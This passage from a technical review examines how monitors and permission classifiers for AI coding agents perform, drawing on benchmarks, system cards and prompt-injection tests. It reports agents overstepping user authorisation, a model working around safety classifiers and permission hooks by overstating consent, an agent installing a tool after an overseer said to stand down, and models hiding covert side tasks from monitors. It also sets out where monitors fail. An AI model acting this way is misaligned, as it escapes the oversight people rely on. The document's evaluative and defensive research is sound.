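| **Published FNR** | 17% overeager, 5.7% leaks | 9.7% overeager, 0.7% or 9.8% injection | None | 7.1% for severity 8–10 |

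Anthropic and Apollo Research got conflicting results on whether more context helps a monitor. Anthropic's classifier did worse when it received the agent's messages and tool results. Apollo's monitor did worse without the agent's messages, while removing tool results made it only slightly worse and saved most of the cost. The difference may come from the tests. Anthropic added both kinds of text together, so the tool results could have caused the whole decline. Apollo used a program to insert bad actions into recordings of real work, and the messages around an inserted action may reveal it more openly than a real agent's messages would. An agent can also more easily mislead a monitor that reads its messages, and an accuracy test on such recordings might not show this weakness.

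A stronger model seems to make a better reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted. But the reviewer delays every action it checks, and developers have mostly chosen reviewers less capable than their best model. Anthropic's default reviewer, Sonnet 5, may have to judge the actions of a considerably more capable Fable model.

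Using a reasoning model to check every action instead is slow and takes a lot of computation. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), such a monitor took 33 seconds per call on one high-end processor, while the three agents it watched took between 6 and 30 seconds per turn. Even in the least demanding case, the monitor used four to eight times as much computation as the agent. If it read only the 8.5% of calls that Anthropic's first stage flags, the average delay would drop to about 3 seconds, plus the time for the first stage.

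Screening can keep the added cost of a monitor to a few percent. Apollo estimates that Watcher adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent and 6–8% to the time. A cheaper version, with Sonnet 4.6 as the final judge, adds 1–3% to the cost but 8–12% to the time, and its recall falls to 88.4%. Cursor's developers also found that models with less reasoning sometimes took longer, because they had difficulty interpreting the policy.

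Most of these rates come from companies that sell the monitor they describe, but an academic test gives some idea of what to expect elsewhere. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful requests and counted the runs in which at least one forbidden action took effect. They then added a checker that read the request, the history and each proposed action. The agents ran on Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, and had written instructions for common procedures.

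| Benchmark | Unsafe runs, no checker | Unsafe runs, with checker | Harmless tasks completed, no checker | Harmless tasks completed, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (online tools) | 30.7% | 6.9% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 66.2% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |
| SafeAgentBench (household robot) | 86.7% | 44.0% | 70.3% | 67.6% |

With the checker in place, unsafe runs still occurred at 22% to 51% of their previous rate. The checker's task differed slightly from auto mode's, because here the user wanted the harm and the checker had to refuse anyway. Performance on harmless tasks fell by up to 7.7 percentage points, probably partly because this checker ended the whole run when it blocked an action. A false alarm therefore left the task unfinished, whereas Claude Code or Codex would have let the agent try another way.

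## Deciding whether the user authorised the action

Suppose an agent runs a command that deletes forty branches, which are separate lines of work, from a team's shared code repository. In one session, the user had listed those forty branches and asked the agent to remove them. In another, the user had typed "clean up old branches", meaning only the copies on their own laptop. The command and its effect are the same in both sessions, but nobody authorised the second deletion. The sessions differ only in what the user said and meant, whereas requests A and B contained different contact numbers.

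### Three questions about intent

Deciding whether the user authorised an action involves three questions that need different evidence: what the user asked for, what the agent is trying to do, and whether the request covers this target and this scale. The common name for this judgment, "intent classification", does not distinguish between them. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a delete command.

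The user's own messages are the evidence of what they asked for. This user asked for some branches to be removed, so the deletion is at least related to the request. The message doesn't specify how old a branch has to be, whose branches count, or whether the shared server is included.

The agent's earlier steps suggest that it wanted to help, but a helpful aim doesn't authorise a deletion. The agent could have issued the same command with a different aim, such as following a planted instruction to delete the same branches. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a model with goals of its own. The response in all four cases is to block the action. The agent's aim matters for what the operator does next, such as deciding whether to keep using that agent.

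To judge whether the request covers this target and this scale, a monitor would need information on who created each branch, whether anyone still uses it, and how many branches the pattern matches. The request probably covers two finished branches of the user's own, but it doesn't clearly cover forty on a shared server. Anthropic's policy is to block the command, because the request was vague, the deletion could not be undone, and the user may have meant only local branches.

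A monitor that gave a single score for how well the action fits the user's intent could easily pass this deletion, since the topic and aim both fit. It is more useful to break the request into parts, as Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They borrow a model of access control from NIST, the US standards institute, in which a decision depends on who is acting, what the action is, which object it affects and in what environment. "Clean up old branches" gives a rough action but no definite object and no environment.

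### Consent that does not reach the action

Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's consent as covering the action.

In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), which does not mention force-pushing over the shared history. In another pattern, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It does not say how many mistakes of each kind there were. If the misses came from its test set of 52 overeager actions, there were only about nine, so "most" of them could mean five or six.

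The problem is hard to fix because the classifier needs the user's messages, which also contain the partly relevant remarks that it misclassifies as consent.

Agents make this mistake too. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a real case in which a researcher asked an agent for any insights from the day. The agent presented a tool as the solution to a configuration problem, and the researcher replied "continué", which in that person's usage meant "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began at once, although a second agent responsible for oversight had told it to stand down. A monitor given only the word "continué" and the install command might well have allowed the installation. It would also have needed the message the researcher was replying to, but auto mode's classifier does not receive the agent's messages.

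### AmPermBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that they had made ambiguous on purpose. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four kinds of maintenance work: deleting code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services, and deleting stored files known as artifacts. For each kind they wrote 32 prompts, 128 in all, by varying three things:

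- **How plainly the user states the action.** The four levels run from "cancel the stale job" to a remark that the job "could use attention".
- **How widely the user describes the target.** The four levels run from one named job to every stale job in a range of ticket numbers.
- **What is at stake.** The work is either in a low-impact area, such as a development queue, or in a high-impact one, such as the production queue.

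Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each prompt once with auto mode on, in an isolated container with mock command-line tools. The sessions produced 253 actions that changed something. The researchers compared auto mode's decision on each action with a list of what the user had authorised.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed (FNR) | Authorised actions blocked (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 (53.1%) | 6 of 57 (10.5%) |
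| Deleting artifacts | 78 of 84 (92.9%) | 1 of 4 (25.0%) |
| Deleting branches | 17 of 22 (77.3%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 (75.0%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| **All 253** | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| **The 160 that the classifier judged** | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall FNR is 73.8% to 87.4%. The other 93 actions (36.8%) never reached the classifier, because they were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file that recorded the system's state instead. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Even a classifier that correctly judged every action it saw would therefore have had an FNR of 51/142, or 36%.

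The classifier did worse on the 160 judged actions than its miss rate alone suggests, because it blocked about 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones. Its false negative and false positive rates add up to 1.02, and random blocking would give 1. It did better on job cancellation, where it blocked 15 of the 30 unauthorised actions it judged and 6 of the 17 authorised ones.

The classifier flagged more actions when the stakes were higher, but it did not get better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Between the low-impact and high-impact prompts, its FNR fell from 88.1% to 74.7% while its FPR rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It also missed more when the user had named a single target (94.4%) than when the user had described a wide range (77.6%), though this pattern did not hold within each kind of task. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to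 the breadth of a command instead of checking whether the user authorised each target, so it may miss a command that deletes a single branch belonging to a colleague.

Auto mode barely changed how the tasks turned out. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely with auto mode on, and 29.7% with no permission checks.

### How the benchmark set its correct answers

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a system can only estimate what a user intended, even after the action, because the outcome influences the user's feedback. A benchmark therefore has to use a rule in place of the user's actual intent.

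AmPermBench uses the ticket number, the owner and the area of the system to determine which targets the user authorised. A request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in the development queue authorises only the user's own jobs for that ticket in that queue. Claude Opus then read each session and decided which targets each action affected and whether all of them were on the authorised list. A human annotator checked 50 of the 253 actions and agreed with Claude Opus on 44.

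A critic could object to several parts of this:

- **Some of the answers go beyond the prompt.** The widest branch prompts ask for deletion of "the stale cleanup-auth branches" in a ticket range, without the word "my". The rule still authorises only the user's own branches, so deleting a colleague's matching branch counts as a violation although the words cover it. This doesn't explain the high FNR, however, because the widest prompts had a lower FNR than the rest.
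- **The branch prompts push the agent to act.** They tell it to act directly instead of asking a follow-up question if it has enough information. This probably led to more unauthorised attempts. The classifier reads the same sentence and may have taken it as consent.
- **Artifact cleanup dominates the misses.** It supplied 78 of the 115, and most of those were edits to a state file that stood in for cloud storage. In a real company, editing a local list would not usually delete the stored files. Leaving this task out lowers the FNR to 37 of 58, or 64%.
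- **The labels are less certain than the check implies.** The researchers changed the six disputed labels and found that the FNR fell only to 79.6%. But those six came from a sample of 50, and the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would mean about 30 disputed labels. If all 30 were misses that a person would have called safe, the FNR would be 76%.

None of these objections brings the rate close to 17%, and Ji and colleagues don't claim that the two figures should match. They placed authorised and forbidden targets side by side, which happens less often in ordinary work. AmPermBench's results are therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode misses harm on an average day, though they are good evidence that it handled vague requests badly in April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and given it more information.

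### Evidence of permission and evidence of effects

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, found that good language models reason well about permission when they are given the evidence. The AmPermBench results therefore may not mean that models are bad at this kind of reasoning. Each scenario in the paper pairs one operation, such as a refund, with four versions of the evidence. The operation is permitted in two versions, for instance through an active delegation, and forbidden in the other two, for instance because someone has withdrawn that delegation, so a reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half of them wrong.

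Two of the eight set-ups, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, classified all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, a model built to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. This is unsurprising, since the text of an unauthorised refund isn't offensive.

The same experiments show that a high blocking rate can be misleading. In one output format, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B allowed no forbidden operations, but 58 of its 80 blocks happened because the system couldn't read its answer. It also completed only 10 of the 80 lawful operations. On 1,215 requests under formal access policies, Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved one. Also requiring approval from a second reviewer, Safeguard, removed that error but led to the refusal of another 171 lawful requests.

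Real sessions rarely include all the evidence a monitor needs to decide whether the user authorised an action, and some of it may not be in the conversation at all. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command. A file in the project determines what `clean` deletes, which could be the build folder in one project and the source code and its history in another. A monitor that reads only the request and the command cannot tell which of these will be deleted.

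Their system, Caper, finds out by running the command:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command and records file changes, connection attempts and reads of secret files, but holds the output back from the agent.
3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

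Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks with a harmful tool, each paired with a safe twin that had the same request and command. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins. Given the full conversation but no report of effects, the same reviewing model allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the twins. Auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% and blocked 3.9%, though it ran with GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier instead of Anthropic's own model. When the reviewing model predicted the effects from the files instead of receiving a report of observed effects, it prevented harm equally well but still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

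This result is strong for local commands, but it doesn't carry over to request B, because a deletion on a remote database can't be tried first and then undone. Wu and colleagues suggest sending such traffic to a proxy that records it and returns placeholder answers. The record would show that the agent tried to delete contact 1041, but not that contact 1041 is a customer.

### Choosing permissions from the task

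An operator can also decide what a task authorises before the agent starts, and withhold all other permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested classifiers that read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions it needs, such as reading a database or sending external email. It used 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments, 500 for training and 100 for testing.

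Noyan compared RoBERTa-large, a small language model (355 million parameters) that he trained on these tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which he gave instructions and six examples. RoBERTa-large granted at least one unnecessary permission on 23% of the test tasks, and Haiku on 42%. These errors leave room for harm, much like false negatives. RoBERTa-large withheld at least one necessary permission on 21% of the tasks, and Haiku on 11%. These errors stop legitimate work, much like false positives. The models scored almost the same on a standard measure that combines both kinds of error (0.881 and 0.886).

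Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and precision (the share of granted permissions that were necessary) should average at least 0.90 across the 15 permissions. No threshold setting for either model met both conditions. The strictest setting for RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.941 but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed.

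Noyan also reports that the full system removed 84.4% of the risk of giving every task all 15 permissions, with each permission weighted by how dangerous it is. Limiting permissions by department alone removed 27.9%. These figures include permissions removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The result is still notable because the model is so small and removes permissions before the agent has read anything an attacker might have planted.

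Noyan concludes that the main limit is now the list of permissions, because one label such as "read the database" covers both harmless and dangerous uses. Permissions for the customer database have the same problem. Limiting permissions to what the task needs would probably stop request C, since deleting contacts doesn't require permission to write notes. But any permission to delete contacts that allows A also allows B, unless someone can restrict it to particular records, as Progent tries to do.

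### When outside information shapes an authorised action

Users often leave out details that the agent has to look up. *MobileGrail* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a hotel's address added to a calendar event. This request authorises the agent to find the address in the booking confirmation, but not to follow an instruction there to forward the itinerary to a stranger. Similarly, "do what Ella tells you" does not by itself authorise a transfer to Ella's account. *AIRGuard* (2026) calls it "authority confusion" when an agent mistakenly treats such outside content as enough reason to act.

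Some monitors look for prompt injections by measuring how much outside text influenced an action. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that measure can also identify authorised actions. A typical case has three versions. In the first two, the agent makes an identical payment to Alice, which the user authorised, but her account number comes from the user in one and from a banking tool in the other. In the third, the money goes to Mallory.

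Moving the account number from the user's message to the tool result made the payment look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both models used to compute the score. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than making the payment unauthorised did. The score still contained some information about attacks, but with a threshold that avoided all false alarms, it caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other.

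AgentWatcher, a monitor that also reasons about what the influential text means, produced a more striking result:

| Outside text | Unauthorised actions flagged | Authorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 21 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Conflicts with the user | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

With text that agreed with the user, the monitor had an FNR of 12.5% and an FPR of 16.7%, which is useful for a hard set of cases. With conflicting text, it flagged everything, so a test that contained only attacks would show perfect detection. Even if the agent ignored the planted instruction and prepared the right payment, the monitor would still flag it. An attacker who couldn't steal the money might therefore still block the payment, although Ahad and colleagues measured only the monitor's flags, not whether the payment went through.

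What the agent does after a block can matter as much as the block itself. In live runs with another monitor, AttriGuard, and conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome fell from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70. The agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of the 13 blocks on unauthorised actions, but after none of the nine blocks on authorised actions. The runs covered only 14 tasks, so these counts are suggestive at best.

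### When to ask the user

If neither the conversation nor the available records settle what the user authorised, the only option left is to ask the user. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) therefore lets an authorisation check return allow, deny or ask. The paper sets the check two conflicting aims: never to silently permit an action the policy does not cover, and to interrupt the user as little as possible.

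Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for when an agent may act without asking. Every request relies on claims that the user takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that only one reservation fits. Let σ be the set of situations that are consistent with everything the agent has observed, and φ the set of situations in which a claim is true. The agent may act if each claim meets at least one of these conditions:

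- **The agent has seen that it holds.** In symbols, σ ⊆ φ, so the claim is true in every situation that the evidence leaves open.
- **The user has settled it.** The agent raised the doubt, and the user's answer supports the action.
- **The agent has disclosed the doubt in time.** It tells the user while the action can still be undone.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has a similar rule. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1958 American legal text under which an agent who should realise that an instruction can be read in conflicting ways is ordinarily not authorised to act. For the old branches, the AI agent can look up who created each one and when it last changed. Only the user can tell it whether "branches" included those on the shared server, so it should ask.

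Agents have often failed to meet this standard. Zhao and colleagues gave 36 earlier models a search that found two matching records. The models acted in 20% of runs when the search listed both records, but in 54% when it listed one and included the other only in a count. The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never acted in either case. But they acted in 93% to 100% of runs when the search returned one record with no sign of the other. An agent can't avoid this mistake by being careful, just as a rule about form can't separate A from B, so the search tool has to show that a second record exists.

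Adding a one-line standing instruction to act only as the user's words authorise reduced the 54% to 9%. However, for most of the models, it also cut the rate of action by more than 20 percentage points when only one record matched and there was nothing to ask about.

Coding agents also tend to guess. Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode vague maintenance requests. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agents acted, they affected the wrong object or went further than necessary. Clearer requests help. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no overeager actions by Claude Code when the prompt stated what the user had authorised. Without that statement, the rate in the same scenarios was 17.1%. A user who adds "only my local branches" to a request may prevent a mistake without the agent having to ask a question.

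When an agent asks for confirmation, the system has to interpret the reply. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends a separate model that reads only the user's message and decides whether it confirms this specific action. Searching for words such as "yes" and "proceed" is simpler but could accept a "yes" to some other question. A stricter check lets through fewer unauthorised actions but also rejects more genuine approvals. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) distinguishes giving information from giving permission. If a customer explains why they want to cancel a booking, the system should still show them the exact cancellation and wait for them to confirm it.

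The main cost of asking is the user's attention. Let q be the chance that the request does not cover the action, H the cost of the harm if it doesn't, r the chance that the user would notice and refuse, and c the cost of the interruption. Compared with simply going ahead, asking is worthwhile when:

q × r × H > c

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user did not mean the shared branches, and that losing them would set the team back ten hours. If the user has a 50% chance of noticing the problem when asked, a question saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 600 = 15 minutes on average, far more than the minute it takes to answer. If the user approves almost everything and would notice only 3% of the time, the saving falls to 0.9 minutes and the question is no longer worth asking.

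Frequent questions tend to lower r, so an unnecessary question also makes later ones less useful. The form of the question also seems to matter. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Still, users seem more likely to properly read a plan that lists the forty branches than a fortieth permission prompt.

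## Monitors under adversarial pressure

Tests on past accidents give some idea of how often a monitor will miss harm from an agent that isn't trying to fool it, such as an overeager agent that deletes the wrong branches. They are a much poorer guide when someone is working against the monitor. A monitor that misses 5% of harmful actions in a test could miss most of an attacker's, because the attacker can look for the kind of action it misses.

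Repeated attempts also raise the risk. Let m be the chance that the monitor misses a single harmful attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With m = 5%, the chance that at least one attempt gets past the monitor is 14% after three attempts and 51% after fourteen. Auto mode helps keep n small by pausing after repeated blocks. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are in practice. A request that fails once may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

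An outsider can put pressure on a monitor by planting hostile text in something it reads. An agent can do so by giving explanations that are more persuasive than accurate, or by hiding its purpose and taking only steps that look ordinary.

### Withholding text from the monitor

Hostile text can mislead a monitor as well as an agent, so the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode doesn't see tool results, the agent's messages, or the descriptions the agent attaches to its tool calls. The classifier can often judge an action without them. If a file tells the agent to send its passwords to an outside address, sending them conflicts with what the user wanted, whatever the file said.

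Without the missing text, the classifier may be unable to tell request A from request B, but an operator can now supply some of the facts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a hook that runs after a tool call can attach a note for the classifier, which treats the note as coming from the application. For the customer database, the hook could look up whether each contact is marked as a test and pass on only the answer. Copying free text from the records would let hostile text reach the classifier again.

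Persuasive explanations can also mislead the models that judge an agent's work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that when an agent's explanations were rewritten but its actions left unchanged, some judge models marked failed web tasks as successful 20 to 30 percentage points more often. Judges that were about equally accurate on the original explanations differed in how much the rewritten ones misled them, so an ordinary accuracy test would not identify the robust judges. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase only from 27 to 18 points. Removing the explanations seems safer than warning the judge about them, but these judges assessed task completion, and a safety monitor might be harder or easier to mislead.

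Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task.

Codex's reviewer reads the agent's messages and tool results, so it is more exposed to manipulation. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated systems running attack tests found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

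### Screening what the agent reads

The agent still has to read web pages and files to do its work, so withholding hostile text from the monitor does not protect the agent. Input screening separately checks that material before the agent reads it. Anthropic's version only adds a warning, so a false alarm disrupts the agent's work less than wrongly blocking an action would.

An injection then has to get past the screen, change what the agent does, and lead to an action that the classifier approves. Suppose the screen misses 10% of planted instructions, the agent follows 5% of those, and the classifier passes 10% of the resulting actions. Only 0.05% of the planted instructions would lead to harm. But each rate has to be measured on what the previous layer let through. An injection subtle enough to pass the screen may also produce a subtler action, which would make the true figure higher than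 separate tests suggest.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, across 129 scenarios, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without the two protective layers and never with them. The figures don't show how much each layer contributed.

Screening takes time because it must examine every result that could carry hostile text. Anthropic explains in *How we contain Claude across products* that it accepts this delay because an attack may leave nothing to find later. Once hostile text has steered the agent into leaking data, the log shows only an authorised request that succeeded.

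### The agent's reasoning as a second signal

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent hides its purpose behind ordinary-looking actions, that text may be the only evidence of what it is doing. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without access to the reasoning. Access helped when the agent mentioned a secret side task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its tool calls. The main tests still had monitors judge actions alone, because the reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect why the agent acted.

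Anthropic treats the two signals as complementary. There is a good case for giving each its own monitor, so that persuasive reasoning can't sway the judgment of the action. If either monitor can stop the agent, the combined false negative rate is at most the lower of the two monitors' rates, but the combined false positive rate can be as high as the sum of theirs.

Reasoning can also reveal the danger late. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tested how early monitors could predict that an agent would follow an injection, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. On banking tasks, all the monitors that read the reasoning scored 0.56 to 0.62 after 512 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). The strong ones reached 0.81 to 0.82 only after 1,024 tokens, and the median length of the reasoning was 1,432 tokens. At the 30% point, both strong monitors gave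 a low risk rating to 6 banking runs and 9 Slack runs that were already certain to follow the injection. In 3 of those banking runs and 6 of those Slack runs, the reasoning did not yet mention the injection, so no monitor could have caught them from the reasoning.

The extra reading also requires a lot of computation. The monitor in *The Agent Knew* used at least 41 to 64 times as much computation as the agent when the agent was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. An alternative, a calculation on the agent's internal state, took 9 to 19 microseconds, but it requires access to the model's internals.

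This signal may also weaken as models improve. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Trusted monitoring

In trusted monitoring, a model believed to be safe, often a weaker one, watches a more capable agent that is not trusted. A weaker model is less able to carry out a hidden plan, so developers have more reason to rely on its reports. A copy of the agent's own model would understand the agent's work better, but it might share any hidden aim the agent had.

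Weaker monitors can misread evidence they have been shown. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* reports 33 banking runs in which the first half of the agent's reasoning already settled that it would follow the injection. Two weaker monitors, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, both gave 9 of these runs a low risk score. Asking the DeepSeek model to predict the agent's next tool call before scoring the risk closed more than half of its gap to the best achievable score, so better instructions can make up for some of the missing ability.

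The other weakness is that a monitor may share the agent's blind spots. If an agent mistakes a live storage volume for a test copy, a monitor with similar training may do the same. Suppose the agent takes a harmful step in 1% of its tasks, and the monitor misses 10% of harmful steps in general. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of tasks end in harm, but this rises to 1% if the monitor overlooks exactly the mistakes that the agent makes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Choosing a monitor from another developer may therefore help less than hoped.

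Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found across ten models that a model is also too lenient about an action that appears as its own earlier turn in the conversation. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a prompt injection. The bias did not appear when the action was presented in a fresh conversation, even if the model was told that it had written the action. The separate model calls in auto mode and Auto-review should therefore avoid this bias, but they don't give the monitor any knowledge that the agent lacks.

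The bias was strongest when models judged actions they had just produced, and much weaker or absent for actions from other sources. Khullar and colleagues point out that a test on fixed examples can therefore make a self-monitoring agent look more reliable than it is.

### The 720-attempt test

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a prompt injection test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test had 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, for example by leaking sensitive data.

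| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with the monitor | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against auto mode, but the Claude models resisted almost all of these attacks even without a monitor. If the 0.09% success rate without a monitor is an average over the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but it provides little evidence of how well the monitor catches them.

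The Codex figures are more informative, since attacks succeeded 69% less often with Auto-review on than in Codex's Full Access mode. But Full Access also removes the sandbox, so some of the reduction may come from the sandbox rather than the reviewer.

If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But they were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If all ten runs of a scenario would always end the same way, the effective sample size is 72 and the limit rises to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested.

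Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A real attacker could tune them against the model and monitor in use. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that several defences did well against fixed attacks on a small open model but let through up to 50% of attacks adapted to them. The adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that training a model on hand-written attacks may not protect it from new ones, even in the same scenario.

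A failed adaptive attack does not prove safety. *RAISED* (2026) reports that its automated search for attacks got no signal it could use to improve its attempts, and declines to count the search's failure as evidence of robustness.

An attack's chance of success also depends on how many times the attacker tries and where the agent operates. Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. With a 0.1% chance on each try, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 10% of the time, so repetition alone could explain the rise. For the earlier Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt with safeguards on, and 78.6% without them.

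Later in August, an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, demonstrated a working attack on Claude Code in auto mode, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Willison (2026) notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that it was not a classic prompt injection. The attack doesn't contradict the result of zero in 720, because the test wasn't designed to cover it. A fixed set of attacks works well for comparing products or checking whether an update has made one worse, but it can't show how a monitor will handle attacks outside the set.

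### Is a monitor a security boundary?

A security boundary is a limit that holds whatever the agent or its monitor decides. Rehberger argues that for a coding agent this means isolation by the operating system and control over outgoing network traffic. Willison agrees that only a sandbox is safe if an attacker might target the agent. When Anthropic published the August results, Willison asked for more independent confirmation and pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode had let through in the study with paid testers. But he accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

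*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, supports the critics. It used an attacker that learned from the defender's responses over hundreds of rounds, with more than 20,000 attacks in all. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the test suited a filter because the harm was the disclosure of a few planted secrets, which code can search for, whereas the text of request B contains no secret.

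An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 provides more direct evidence for the critics' view. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. A monitor that looks for departures from the user's wishes has little to detect when the harmful instruction comes from the user. Auto mode's hard-deny rule would now cover such a command, but only if the classifier recognises what the command does.

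The developers don't claim that their monitors are a security boundary. Anthropic's documentation states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and by Rehberger's paraphrase, the company told him it was a best-effort classifier. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems like Auto-review to give firm guarantees, and add that a model hiding its intent could make requests that look harmless or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

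Critics and developers mostly agree on what a monitor is, but critics compare it with a well-built sandbox, while developers compare it with what users actually do. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. For those users, a monitor that misses one overeager action in six is a large improvement.

Isolating an agent can also fail. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that limits which addresses it can reach. An outside researcher showed that files could still leave through Anthropic's own interface, which Cowork needs to function. The virtual machine also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers.

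Isolation should remove whatever access the task doesn't need, and a monitor should cover the access that remains. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier rereads that message at each check, but the limit can disappear if the harness drops the message when shortening a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. For the customer database, the equivalent is a token that cannot delete contacts, which would stop both request A and request B.

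## Reviewing transcripts after the fact

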